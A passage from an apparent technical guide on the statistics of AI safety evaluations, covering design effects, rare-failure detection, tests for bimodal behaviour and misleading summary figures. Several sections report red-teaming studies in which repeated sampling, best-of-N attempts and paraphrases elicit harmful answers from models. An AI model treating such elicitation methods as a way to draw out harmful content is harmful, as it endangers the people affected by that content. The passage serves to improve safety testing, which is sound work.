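The first factor on the right is the variance that $km$ independent outputs would give. The factor in brackets is the *design effect*, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Dividing the number of outputs by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent outputs that would give an equally precise estimate. For 100 prompts with ten outputs each, the effective sample size is 1,000 for model A and 100 for model B.

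*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people in their answers, collected 2,400 outputs, about twenty per prompt. The intraclass correlation was 0.258, which gives a design effect of 5.90 and reduces the effective sample size to 407.

More repeats can't make up for this. As $m$ grows, the effective number of outputs for a single prompt approaches but never exceeds $1/\rho$. At $\rho = 0.258$, a million outputs for one prompt give the evaluator less information about the overall failure rate than one output for each of four prompts. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found the same limit for graders. On one dataset, ten ratings of the same item by the same model gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings, so repeating a grader's rating removes little of its error.

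For larger models, $\rho$ has been measured on tests of whether answers are correct. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran commercial models 64 times on each of 50 questions that required combining facts from several documents. The intraclass correlation $\rho$ was 0.50 for GPT-5, 0.69 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.71 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At 0.69, a sample of 100 prompts with ten outputs each gives about as much information as 139 independent outputs. On the hardest level of another test, $\rho$ was 0.30 for GPT-4o and 0.63 for GPT-5. They ran these tests in October 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. A model that misbehaves once in 10,000 outputs may also vary between prompts quite differently from one that gets half its questions right, so an evaluator who wants $\rho$ for a safety test will have to measure it.

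Even a test with one output per prompt can have clustered data if the prompts are related. Safety benchmarks often contain many prompts built from one template. Kaur calculates that with 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1 within templates, the design effect is 3.4, so the effective sample size is 29% of the nominal one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect on three published tests with Anthropic models. On DROP, where many questions concern the same passage of text, the correct standard error was 3.05 times the naive one, so the test had about a ninth of the information its size suggested. On another reading test the ratio was only 1.10.

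### Models between A and B

To calculate detection chances for intermediate models, the evaluator needs a distribution for the elicitation probabilities. A common choice is the beta distribution, which appeared earlier as a way to express beliefs about a single rate. Here it describes how the rate varies from prompt to prompt. With parameters $a$ and $b$, the failure rate is $a/(a+b)$ and the intraclass correlation is $1/(a+b+1)$. The number of failures among $m$ outputs for a prompt then follows a *beta-binomial* distribution, and the chance that there are none is

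$$P_0(m) = \prod_{j=0}^{m-1}\frac{b+j}{a+b+j}$$

For $k$ prompts, the chance of at least one failure is $1-P_0(m)^k$. The table shows this chance for 1,000 outputs with the failure rate fixed at 0.1%.

| $\rho$ | 1,000 prompts × 1 | 100 prompts × 10 | 10 prompts × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (model A) | 63.2% | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| 0.1 | 63.2% | 50.3% | 20.5% |
| 0.25 | 63.2% | 38.2% | 10.5% |
| 0.5 | 63.2% | 25.4% | 5.1% |
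| 1 (model B) | 63.2% | 9.5% | 1.0% |

Kaur warns against skipping the beta-binomial and putting the effective sample size into the earlier detection formula, because the design effect describes variance. At $\rho = 0.25$, the 100-prompt design has an effective sample size of 308, and this shortcut gives a 26.5% chance of detection instead of 38.2%. A few prompts with many failures each raise the variance a great deal, but detection needs only one failure. The shortcut also overstates the upper bound after a clean sample, giving 0.97% where the beta-binomial gives 0.62%. Kaur also advises against putting the effective size into a Clopper-Pearson interval, partly because the interval requires a whole number of independent trials.

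The beta-binomial has only two parameters, so it can't describe a model that fails on 0.05% of outputs for most prompts and on every output for a few. An evaluator who suspects such a mixture would do better to quote the bound for model B as the worst case.

### When to buy prompts and when to buy repeats

New prompts improve an estimate of the overall failure rate more than extra answers to the same prompts do. With the total number of outputs fixed, $V_{\text{within}}/km$ doesn't change, and only more prompts reduce $V_{\text{between}}/k$. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 outputs and a variance between questions five times that within them. Asking 100 questions four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than asking ten questions forty times each. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for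 a different quantity, and finds that one output per prompt is optimal if new prompts are independent and free.

The advantage also appears with real data. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* compared ways of using a fixed budget on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, where differences between questions made up 80% of the variance. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan that added more questions first and then more wordings of them.

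Prompts are not always free, though. If an expert has to write each one, and a new prompt costs as much as $c$ outputs, the number of outputs per prompt that gives the smallest variance for the money is

$$m^{*} = \sqrt{c\,\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

Suppose a prompt costs as much as twenty outputs. The best number of outputs per prompt is about eight if $\rho$ is 0.25 and four or five if $\rho$ is 0.5. For model A the formula gives infinity, since she could learn everything from one prompt. But she would have to try several prompts to know that she has model A.

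Once no more prompts are available, the only option left is to sample more outputs per prompt, and the benefit of each extra output falls quickly. In Miller's example, elicitation probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so $\rho$ is one third. Compared with one output per prompt, two outputs reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number can reduce it by more than two thirds.

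Sampling more answers to each prompt is better when the evaluator cares about particular prompts. If she wants to know how often a model gives working instructions for one specific poison, the variance between prompts is irrelevant, and only more outputs for that request will help.

They are also useful for comparing two models on the same prompts. A hard question tends to be hard for both, so much of the variation between prompts cancels when she takes the difference. In Wang's data, what remained came mostly from the random draws. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant when he compared their overall scores from single outputs. Comparing them question by question and averaging over repeated outputs brought this down to between 2 and 4 points. (*Who Gets Named* likewise drops the design-effect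 correction when it compares models on shared prompts, because there it would correct in the wrong direction.)

Another reason to repeat each prompt is that someone who wants a harmful answer can keep asking. The relevant quantity is then the chance of at least one harmful answer in $N$ attempts at a request, averaged over requests. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, calculate it from the beta-binomial formula above. They show that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one type of attack was less likely than another to succeed on the first attempt but more likely to succeed at least once in fifteen. Fitting the beta distribution doesn't take many attempts. In a simulation with 159 requests, ten attempts per request gave much better estimates of its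 parameters than five, and fifty were nearly as good as a thousand. But the fitted values describe one set of requests under one method of attack, and Feng and colleagues caution that they may change with the requests.

*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) tests a method that chooses the prompt for each new output to reduce uncertainty about the final result as much as possible. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, the method had tried only 26% of the prompts after drawing as many outputs as there were prompts. That may suit its purpose, but an evaluator looking for a model like B should first run every prompt once.

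### Ten thousand answers to one request

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) compared a single output per prompt with many. They gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without any jailbreak. For each request, they took one greedy output and drew 10,000 outputs at temperature 1. A grader model scored every output from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful.

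| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy output | Requests with at least one harmful output in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each failed on five of the 313 requests. When Angell and colleagues sampled instead, Llama-3.1-8B at first produced a harmful output on fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order changed after 1,000 samples per request. After 10,000, the share of requests with a harmful output was about ten percentage points higher for Llama-3.1-8B. An evaluator who took 100 samples per request would therefore have ranked the two models in the opposite order from one who took 10,000.

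The right-hand column shows roughly how many requests have an elicitation probability above one in 10,000, since a request at that level has a 63% chance of producing a harmful output at least once in 10,000 draws. The column is easy to misread as a failure rate, but a model could have 74% of its requests at three in 10,000 and still fail on only about 0.02% of outputs. That model would be far safer for people who ask once than a model that always fails on 1.6% of requests and never on the others, but far worse for people willing to ask thousands of times.

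Grader error is a more serious worry, because even a tiny rate of false alarms matters over 10,000 outputs. If the grader wrongly flagged two harmless outputs in 100,000, that alone would produce Olmo-3-7B's figure of about 18%. The false-alarm rate would have to be about seven times higher to explain the result for Llama-3.1-8B. Nothing suggests that all the flagged outputs were false alarms, and a grader is probably less likely to misjudge a flat refusal than a rambling reply. Still, Angell and colleagues list grader error among their limitations, and a figure based on the worst of 10,000 outputs is unusually sensitive to such errors.

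The experiment also changes the decoding and the number of outputs together, so the table doesn't show how much a single output at temperature 1 would have caught. The broader finding, that many requests have small but non-zero elicitation probabilities, doesn't depend on this.

Testing new wordings of a request may reveal more than repeating the same one. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of almost every request, none meant to trick the model under test. They estimated the probability that each wording would elicit a failure by importance sampling, which can measure rates too low for direct counting. For Phi-4, one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes had an estimated probability of about one in a million, while its worst paraphrase had a probability of 19%. An evaluator who sampled 26 outputs for that request would have almost no chance of seeing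 a failure if she repeated the original wording, but at least a 19% chance if she tried each wording once.

### Are three samples per prompt enough?

Larsen found that up to 28% of harmful requests received more than one kind of label. He also tried to work out how many outputs per request an evaluator needs. For each request, he treated the most common label among Llama 3.1 8B's twenty outputs as the correct one. He then drew smaller samples from the same twenty and checked how often their most common label matched it.

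| Outputs per request | Agreement with the majority label |
|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5% |
| 3 | 95.1% |
| 5 | 96.3% |
| 10 | 97.8% |

Based on these figures, Larsen recommends at least three outputs per prompt for benchmarks and ten or more for decisions about deployment. In the abstract, Larsen is more careful and rejects a single number, suggesting one output under greedy decoding, three at low temperature and more at higher temperatures. At temperature 1, three outputs matched the majority of five only 94.8% of the time.

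The advice may suit someone who wants to know what a model usually does with a request, but agreement with the majority label is the wrong target when the failure is the minority label. Suppose a model refuses a request 90% of the time and gives a harmful answer 10% of the time. The majority label of three outputs will be refusal 97.2% of the time, which looks like excellent reliability. But 73% of such samples contain no harmful answer, and most of the others contain one that the majority vote hides.

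| Elicitation probability | Majority of three is "refusal" | At least one failure in three | Outputs for a 95% chance of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 78.4% | 65.7% | 9 |
| 10% | 97.2% | 27.1% | 29 |
| 1% | 99.97% | 3.0% | 299 |
| 0.1% | over 99.99% | 0.3% | 2,995 |

As the failure becomes rarer, agreement with the majority approaches 100% while the chance of seeing the failure approaches zero. An evaluator who wants to catch failures should decide which elicitation probability would worry her and look up the number of outputs needed in the last column. At 10%, testing Larsen's 876 requests would take about 25,000 outputs per model.

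The same objection applies to a single greedy output. Larsen found that one greedy output agreed with the majority of five 98.7% of the time, but those five were also greedy. The table from Angell and colleagues shows that, for Llama-3.1-8B, a greedy test reveals little about what the model can produce at temperature 1. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this changes the model's behaviour.

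Larsen looks at failures directly in one place, using the 454 combinations of model and request, across four models, that produced at least one full answer to the harmful request. For these, the median expected number of attempts needed to get a full answer was two. But twenty outputs per combination are too few to detect rarer failures reliably. A combination that gives a full answer 1% of the time has only an 18% chance of being among the 454, and one that does so 0.01% of the time has a 0.2% chance. The median therefore describes only combinations that fail often enough to show up in a small sample.

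Larsen's models had between 7 and 12 billion parameters, and he leaves open whether larger models behave the same way. To judge a developer's own test, a reader needs to know the number of prompts, the number of outputs for each prompt, and how the failures were spread among the prompts. In a preliminary review of nine public documents on leading models, Kaur found only one result that included exact counts of both harmful cases and total cases. None of the nine documents reported how strongly outputs for the same prompt were correlated.

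## Two-mode behaviour and the samples needed to recognise it

Model B always fails on one prompt in a thousand and never on the others, so its elicitation probabilities have two modes, at 0 and 1. Behaviour can also have two modes without any failures. A model might answer medical questions with either a two-line referral to a doctor or a two-page essay, and almost never with anything in between. Someone who had read five responses, all referrals, would have no reason to expect the essay.

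### What counts as two modes

Suppose each output has a numerical score, such as its length or a harmfulness rating. The distribution of scores is unimodal if its density rises to a single peak and then falls, and bimodal if it has two peaks with a dip between them. It is a matter of judgement how deep the dip must be to matter, but it is deep when the scores form two separate clusters.

Two-mode behaviour is distinct from high variance and from skew. Scores spread evenly from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of 29 but no separate peaks, while two tight clusters at 40 and 60 have a standard deviation of only 10. A skewed distribution, with a long tail on one side, can still have a single peak. A rare failure may technically form a second peak, but one so small that a sample shows a single cluster and perhaps an outlier.

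A mixture is the easiest thing to confuse with bimodality. *UNPREDICTABENCH* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can draw random numbers from a stated distribution. One of its "multimodal" tasks asks for a number from one exponential distribution with probability 55% and from another with probability 45%. Both exponentials have their highest density at zero and fall from there, so the mixture has only one peak.

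Even two bell curves with different centres can merge into one peak. Take two equally common normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and measure scores in units of that standard deviation from the midpoint, so that the means lie at $-d$ and $+d$. Setting the slope of the combined density to zero gives

$$x = d\tanh(dx)$$

The midpoint, $x=0$, always solves this equation. The right-hand side has slope $d^2$ there and flattens out further away. If $d$ is 1 or less, the right-hand side never rises above the line $x$ for positive $x$, so the midpoint is the only solution and the only peak. If $d$ is more than 1, the right-hand side is above the line just past the midpoint and crosses it later, which adds a peak on each side and makes the midpoint a dip. The density therefore has two peaks only when the means are more than two standard deviations apart. At 2.5 standard deviations,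 the density at the midpoint is only 13% below the peaks, and at 3 it is 36% below.

A smaller second group has to be further from the larger one to form its own peak, because it sits on the slope of the larger group's peak. The same calculation with unequal groups gives a minimum separation of about 3.0 standard deviations when the smaller group makes up 20% of outputs, 3.3 at 10% and 4.1 at 1%.

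### Within a prompt, across prompts or across training runs

The referral and the essay could both be answers to one prompt, or they could come from two kinds of prompt, each of which reliably gets one style of answer. As with models A and B, the only way to distinguish the two cases is to repeat prompts.

Detecting two modes in the elicitation probabilities also requires repeated outputs from each prompt, and a few may not be enough. Suppose half of the prompts have an elicitation probability of 30% and the other half 70%. With five outputs per prompt, each estimated probability has a standard error of about 20 percentage points, so the two groups are less than two standard errors apart. The counts of failures per prompt then form a single flat-topped hump, however many prompts are tested. With twenty outputs per prompt, the standard error halves and the counts have two peaks, at about six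 and fourteen failures.

Two modes can also appear across training runs. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers, using 200 random seeds for each model size, and tested them on longer sums than they had seen in training. At many sizes, the accuracies fell into a high cluster and a low one. They then took a small pretrained language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and randomly reset its last layers in 80 ways. They continued training each version on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. When MMLU made up 10% of the training data, one cluster of models stayed near 0% accuracy because they had not learned to answer in the required format. The other cluster scored at or above 25%, the level of random guessing. With more than 20% MMLU data, all 80 models scored around or above that level.

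*Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) reports an earlier case from ordinary fine-tuning. On two small datasets, scores across random seeds had two peaks, and one peak consisted of failed runs that did little better than always giving the most common answer.

Many measures don't show two modes. *PolyPythias* (2025), which covers fifty pretraining runs, found language modelling largely stable across seeds. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that the 80 models' losses on their general training data formed a single smooth peak. Two modes seem more likely where a model either learns a particular skill or rule or doesn't. In a test of English grammar, for example, most of their six-layer models always applied the correct rule, while some always applied a wrong one.

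Testing one released model samples only one training run, so repeated prompts can show which cluster that model belongs to, but not that the other cluster exists.

### How many outputs show the smaller mode

If the smaller mode makes up a share $w$ of outputs, a sample of $n$ outputs contains none from that mode with probability $(1-w)^n$, by the detection formula used earlier for rare failures. A sample of five contains no outputs from a 20% mode 33% of the time, and a sample of ten contains none from a 10% mode 35% of the time. An evaluator who reads five or ten answers per prompt will therefore often see only the larger mode and find the model consistent.

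A single case could still be an outlier, so three similar cases are a reasonable minimum for recognising a mode, though the number is a matter of judgement. The probability of seeing at least three is

$$1-\sum_{j=0}^{2}\binom{n}{j}w^j(1-w)^{n-j}$$

| Share of the smaller mode | Outputs for a 95% chance of at least one case | of at least three cases |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 30 |
| 10% | 29 | 61 |
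| 5% | 59 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 6,300 |

These figures assume that outputs are sampled independently from the distribution being studied. They are numbers of prompts if the two modes appear across prompts, and numbers of training runs if the modes appear across runs. Thirty training runs would be feasible for a small model but not for a large one.

An evaluator who has seen both clusters must still show that few outputs fall between them. Suppose she decides in advance which scores count as the middle and finds none there in 61 outputs. By the rule of three, up to about 5% of outputs could still fall in the middle, half as many as in a mode that contains 10% of outputs. The evidence is weaker if she picks the emptiest stretch after looking at the scores, because most small samples have an empty stretch somewhere.

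### Three tests for two modes

A histogram is the natural first step, but its shape depends on the bar width, and with thirty scores it can show almost any pattern. Formal tests use a rule instead of visual judgement, though each one tests for something slightly different.

**The dip test.** J. A. and P. M. Hartigan published this test in 1985. It starts by sorting the scores and plotting, for each value $x$, the fraction of scores at or below $x$. If the distribution has one peak, this curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. If it has two, the curve flattens in the gap and then steepens again. The test finds the single-peaked curve $G$ that stays closest to the observed curve $F_n$ and takes the largest vertical distance between them:

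$$D = \min_{G\ \text{unimodal}}\ \max_x\,|F_n(x)-G(x)|$$

The test then compares $D$ with the values from samples of the same size drawn from a flat distribution. A flat distribution is on the borderline of having a single peak, so this comparison makes false alarms uncommon, but it also makes the test miss two groups that overlap too much to leave a dip.

It also loses power quickly as the smaller mode shrinks. If both clusters are nearly points, $D$ is half the smaller cluster's share $w$, or 0.05 for a 10% mode. With a flat distribution, one in twenty samples of 100 outputs gives a $D$ of roughly 0.05 or more, and this threshold shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size. So the evaluator needs very roughly $1/w^2$ outputs for an even chance of a significant result. That is about 100 outputs for a 10% mode, 10,000 for a 1% mode and a million for a 0.1% mode. Real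 clusters have some width, so they need more. By comparison, 628 outputs would probably contain at least three cases of the 1% mode.

**The bimodality coefficient.** This is a single number that needs no model fitting:

$$BC = \frac{s^2+1}{k}$$

The skewness, $s$, is the average cubed distance from the mean, and the kurtosis, $k$, is the average fourth power of that distance, both measured in standard deviations. Software usually adds a small correction for sample size. A distribution with all its values at two points has a bimodality coefficient of 1. A flat distribution has a coefficient of 5/9, or about 0.555, and the usual rule treats anything higher as a sign of two modes. This rule is unreliable, as some simple cases show.

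| Distribution | Peaks | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 0.333 |
| Exponential | 1 | 0.556 |
| Square of a normal variable | 1 | 0.600 |
| Two equal normals, 3 standard deviations apart | 2 | 0.490 |
| Normals with shares of 90% and 10%, 5 standard deviations apart | 2 | 0.616 |
| Normals with shares of 99% and 1%, 5 standard deviations apart | 2 | 0.261 |

A long tail can push a single-peaked distribution over the bimodality coefficient's threshold. An equal mixture of two normal distributions doesn't reach the threshold until their means are 3.7 standard deviations apart, when the gap is already easy to see. A 1% mode lowers the coefficient below that of a normal distribution, because a few distant scores raise the kurtosis more than they raise the squared skewness.

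**Comparing one group with two.** Another method fits a single normal distribution and a mixture of two normals to the scores, then compares them by the Bayesian information criterion:

$$\mathrm{BIC} = q\ln n - 2\ln \hat L$$

Here $\hat L$ is the probability density that the fitted model gives to the observed scores, and $q$ is the number of quantities fitted. The model with the lower BIC is preferred. A single normal has two quantities, a mean and a standard deviation, while a mixture of two normals has two means, two standard deviations and the share of scores in one group, which makes five. To fit the mixture, software starts from a guess, calculates the probability that each score belongs to each group, uses those probabilities to update the means, standard deviations and share, and repeats until the values stop changing. With 100 scores, the three extra quantities add 13.8 to the mixture's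 BIC, so its log-likelihood has to be at least 6.9 higher than the single normal's for the mixture to be preferred.

Comparing the fit of one normal distribution with that of a mixture of two can detect groups that overlap too much to form two peaks, which the dip test can't do. But if the scores come from one skewed distribution, neither model is right, and with enough data the mixture will fit better even though there is only one group. If a rare mode contributes only one score to a sample of 100, the fitting procedure can also narrow one of the mixture's normal distributions around that score, increasing the likelihood without limit. Software prevents this by setting a minimum width, but the result can then depend on that width.

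None of the three can detect a cluster from one or two cases. As the smaller mode shrinks, the question changes from what shape the distribution has to whether a rare behaviour happens at all. The evaluator can then stop testing for a second peak and treat the behaviour as a rare failure, with its own grader and an upper confidence bound on its rate.

### The tests on data with a known answer

Nobody knows for certain how many groups real outputs fall into, so van Rooyen's *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (September 2026) used simulated data. The paper concerns a theory of conscious access in the brain, which predicts that a faint stimulus either registers or doesn't, with nothing in between. Van Rooyen wants to run a similar test on a language model by giving it texts with zero to eight clues about an unnamed concept and reading a single number from its internal activations.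 He first measured how often such a test would be wrong.

Each simulated dataset had 10,752 readings from 64 concepts, with 1,536 at each of seven clue counts. Formulas generated the readings, without a language model. In 12,000 *graded* datasets, the readings rose smoothly with the number of clues. These datasets came from twelve settings that differed in how much the concepts varied and how skewed the readings were. In 600 *two-state* datasets, also from twelve settings, each reading came from a low or a high state, and more clues made the high state more likely. The dip test and the BIC comparison were then applied at two, three and four clues. The dip test's threshold was adjusted for testing three clue counts, and the BIC rule required two groups to fit better by more than 10 points at one or more of them.

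| Method | Two-state datasets found, of 600 | Graded datasets wrongly split, of 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Dip test | 18 | 0 |
| BIC | 412 | 5,577 |
| van Rooyen's own procedure | 599 | 0 |

All of BIC's false alarms came from six of the twelve graded settings, where it split 93% of the datasets. In those settings, the concepts differed from one another or the readings were skewed. If three clues are enough for some concepts and too few for others, the readings at three clues will spread out or even form two groups, even though each concept responds smoothly. A single normal distribution did fit poorly in these settings, but not because the readings came from two states.

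Simulated brain recordings in the same study show the effect of pooling more directly. BIC selected two groups in 90 of 100 sets that had a graded response and no extra variation between trials. When van Rooyen rescaled each participant's readings by that person's own noise level, the number fell to zero. The apparent groups had come from combining participants with low-noise and high-noise recordings. An evaluator who pools scores from different prompts could make the same mistake, and could correct it by rescaling each prompt's scores by that prompt's own noise level.

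Some of the dip test's 582 misses may not be errors. In the brain simulations, the two states were about 1.2 to 1.5 standard deviations apart, which is too close to produce two peaks, and the dip test did not find two. If most of the misses have the same cause, the test's result of one peak was correct, but the test could not detect the two states behind it. An evaluator needs to look for peaks to find out whether users will get two distinct kinds of answer, but finding out whether two mechanisms are at work requires a model of how each would behave.

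Van Rooyen's procedure fits several graded models and several two-state models, then checks which family better predicts readings from concepts left out of the fitting. Its near-perfect score is partly due to the choice of data, since all twelve graded settings came from the same models that the procedure fits and none was close to the borderline. Its uncertainty intervals were also too narrow in six of the twelve, and van Rooyen acknowledges that it can't yet support a firm decision. An evaluator can still apply the idea behind it before trusting a test for two modes, by simulating single-peaked scores with the same skew and differences between prompts as her own, running the test on them and counting the false positives.

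### Are the accuracies in DiagnosticIQ bimodal?

In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) report a two-mode pattern in real models. Their benchmark, released in May 2026, tests whether models can choose the right repair or inspection after a sensor alarm on a boiler, chiller or similar machine. The main analysis uses 5,180 multiple-choice questions generated from 118 rules written by engineers, about 44 per rule. They calculated each model's accuracy on each rule and described the results as sharply bimodal. They think this suggests that models recognise familiar rules instead of reasoning about the conditions in each question.

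Accuracy varies between rules. Its standard deviation averaged 0.222, whereas sampling noise alone would give about 0.07 for a model that gets 75% right if every question were equally hard. This shows that some rules are harder than others, but not that accuracy has two modes. A beta distribution with a mean of 75% and the same standard deviation has a single peak, at 100%.

The other figures are evidence against two modes. On average, 18.8% of rules had an accuracy of at most 10% or at least 90%, while 31.2% had one between 40% and 60%. The two extremes together span 20 percentage points, the same as the middle range, so accuracies were more concentrated in the middle. The bimodality coefficient averaged 0.439, well below the threshold of 0.555. For the top two models, De Silva and colleagues report 0.586 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) and 0.547, so only one exceeds the threshold, although they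 write that both do. The higher value could result from skew, since the strongest models' accuracies cluster at the high end. An individual model might still have two modes, but these figures don't establish it.

The paper's effective sample size of about 130 also looks too low. It is based on an intraclass correlation of 0.896. For a model that gets 75% of questions right, the total variance is 0.1875, and the variance between rules is at most $0.222^2$, or 0.049, so the correlation can't be much above 0.26. The reported value is close to the reliability of a rule's average over 45 questions, which is a different quantity. De Silva and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals directly from the rule averages, which were 3.2 times as wide as the naive ones. That implies a design effect of about ten and an effective sample of about 500 questions.

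A better candidate for two modes comes from the paper's test of nine human practitioners on 40 of the questions. Twelve questions received no correct answers, nine received between one and five, and 19 received six or more. With only 40 questions, these results at most suggest two modes.

### When the scale makes the modes

Whether a distribution has two modes can depend on the units. Suppose prompts vary smoothly in how strongly they push a model towards failure, so that the log-odds of failure, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, follow a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2. This distribution has one peak, but the distribution of the failure probability $p$ for the same prompts has two, near 2% and 98%. The second peak appears whenever the standard deviation of the log-odds is above $\sqrt 2$, because converting to probabilities squeezes the strongly negative values towards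 0 and the strongly positive ones towards 1. Both descriptions are correct, but the two peaks are not evidence for two kinds of prompt. It still matters to users that about 27% of the prompts fail either less than 10% or more than 90% of the time.

Coarse grading can hide modes. If a grader rates outputs from 1 to 5 and the shares are 5%, 40%, 10%, 40% and 5%, there are peaks at 2 and 4. Merging ratings 2 to 4 into a single "partial answer" category gives shares of 5%, 90% and 5%, with one peak. Coarse grading can also create modes, since a grader who avoids the middle rating leaves a gap at 3 even if the outputs vary continuously. The dip test assumes continuous scores, so it can treat each allowed rating as a cluster. Ratings with shares of 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% have a single peak, but the jumps in their cumulative curve make $D$ at least 0.10, which the test would count as significant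 in a sample of 100.

In Zhao and colleagues' addition task, an answer counted as correct only if every digit was right, which could turn small differences between models into an apparent split. To check for this, they also measured each model's loss on the worst token of each answer, which is continuous, and still found two clusters. On MMLU, the dip test rejected a single peak in the loss with $p<0.001$. In some settings, the loss showed clusters that accuracy had hidden, for example among models trained on only 5% MMLU data, most of which had near-zero accuracy.

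Free text is harder because it has no natural scale. The evaluator has to turn each output into numbers, and different ways of doing this give different clusters. The referrals and essays from the medical example separate clearly by length, but they might not separate by the advice they give if the essays also end by telling the reader to see a doctor.

Abaskohi and colleagues asked models to shuffle short lists at random. To compare the results with true shuffles, they reduced each list to one number that depends only on which item comes first. They describe this number as a convenient summary, not a full account of the ordering. A model that picked the first item at random but always left the others in their original order would match a true shuffle on this measure, although it would produce only three of the six possible orders of a three-item list.

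A common approach for longer texts is to convert each one into a list of several hundred numbers with an embedding model, which gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. A clustering program then groups the lists. But many clustering programs return as many groups as the user asks for, whether or not there are gaps between them. Also, with hundreds of numbers per output and only a hundred outputs, the sample will nearly always split neatly in two along some direction by chance.

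It is safer to choose the measure before looking at the outputs, based on a difference that would matter, such as whether an output contains a refusal or a drug recommendation. If the evaluator doesn't know what to look for, she can search for two groups in one half of the outputs, write down the rule that separates them, and apply it to the other half. A gap that appeared by chance in the first half will probably disappear in the second.

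## What averages and other summary figures conceal

Most evaluations report one or two summary figures instead of the individual scores. Suppose two models are graded from 0 to 100. One scores 80 on every output, while the other scores 100 on four-fifths of its outputs and 0 on the rest. Both have a mean of 80, so a reader who sees only the mean can't tell that the second model gives a worthless answer a fifth of the time.

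| Summary | Steady model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 80 | 80 |
| Median | 80 | 100 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 40 |
| Lowest score in a large sample | 80 | 0 |
| Share of outputs below 50 | 0% | 20% |
| Share of outputs below 90 | 100% | 20% |
| Histogram | one bar at 80 | bars at 0 and 100 |

The median makes the erratic model look better, and it would stay at 100 even if 49% of the outputs scored zero. The minimum shows that a zero can happen but not how often. It also depends on the sample size, since ten outputs from the erratic model contain no zero 11% of the time. Which model has the higher failure rate depends on the pass mark, because the erratic model fails more often at a pass mark of 50 but the steady model fails every time at 90. The histogram avoids these problems because it keeps all the scores.

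### Why the standard deviation doesn't settle the shape

For the erratic model, the mean and standard deviation are enough to identify the distribution of scores, because no other distribution on a scale from 0 to 100 with a mean of 80 has a standard deviation as high as 40. Lower standard deviations can occur with many different distributions. For example, one model might score 60 half the time and 100 the other half, while another scores 85 on 16 of every 17 outputs and 0 on the other. Both have a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 20, but the first never scores below 60 and the second fails completely on about 6% of its outputs.

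In 1973, the statistician Francis Anscombe published the classic demonstration that summary figures can hide differences between datasets. Anscombe's quartet is four datasets of eleven points each, with almost identical means, variances and correlations. *Same Stats, Different Graphs* (Matejka and Fitzmaurice, 2017) describes how different they look when plotted. The first is a noisy straight line, the second is a curve, and the third is a straight line with one outlier. In the fourth, all the points but one lie on a vertical line.

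Nobody knows how Anscombe found his numbers, so Matejka and Fitzmaurice wrote a program to generate similar datasets. It moves a few points slightly at random and rejects any change that alters the means, standard deviations or correlation at the second decimal place. It is more likely to keep the remaining changes if they bring the points closer to a chosen picture. After 200,000 rounds, which took about ten minutes on a laptop, the program had turned a shapeless cloud of 182 points into the picture.

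They also applied the method to a single variable, which is closer to a list of evaluation scores. Six distributions of different shapes had the same median, the same quartiles and therefore identical boxplots. Replacing the mean and standard deviation with quartiles doesn't solve the problem, then. (All three quartiles of the erratic model are 100, because its zeros make up less than a quarter of the outputs.)

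Anscombe, Matejka and Fitzmaurice designed their datasets to have matching summary figures, and real scores will rarely match so closely. The datasets prove that these figures don't determine the shape of the data, but they don't show how often the figures mislead people in real evaluations.

### Success on one try, on any try and on every try

When a grader labels outputs only right or wrong, a model's average success rate conceals how its success rate varies from prompt to prompt. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes many papers on agents for reporting only this average, often from a single run of each task. One run per task is not enough data to recover that variation.

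Two other measures use repeated outputs. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of $k$ outputs for a prompt succeeds, and *pass^k* (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all $k$ succeed. Both are averaged over prompts. For a single prompt with success probability $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

Pass@k suits programming, where a developer can run tests on several attempts and keep one that works. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k for jobs such as customer service, where the agent has to succeed every time.

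The following three models all have an average success rate of 80%.

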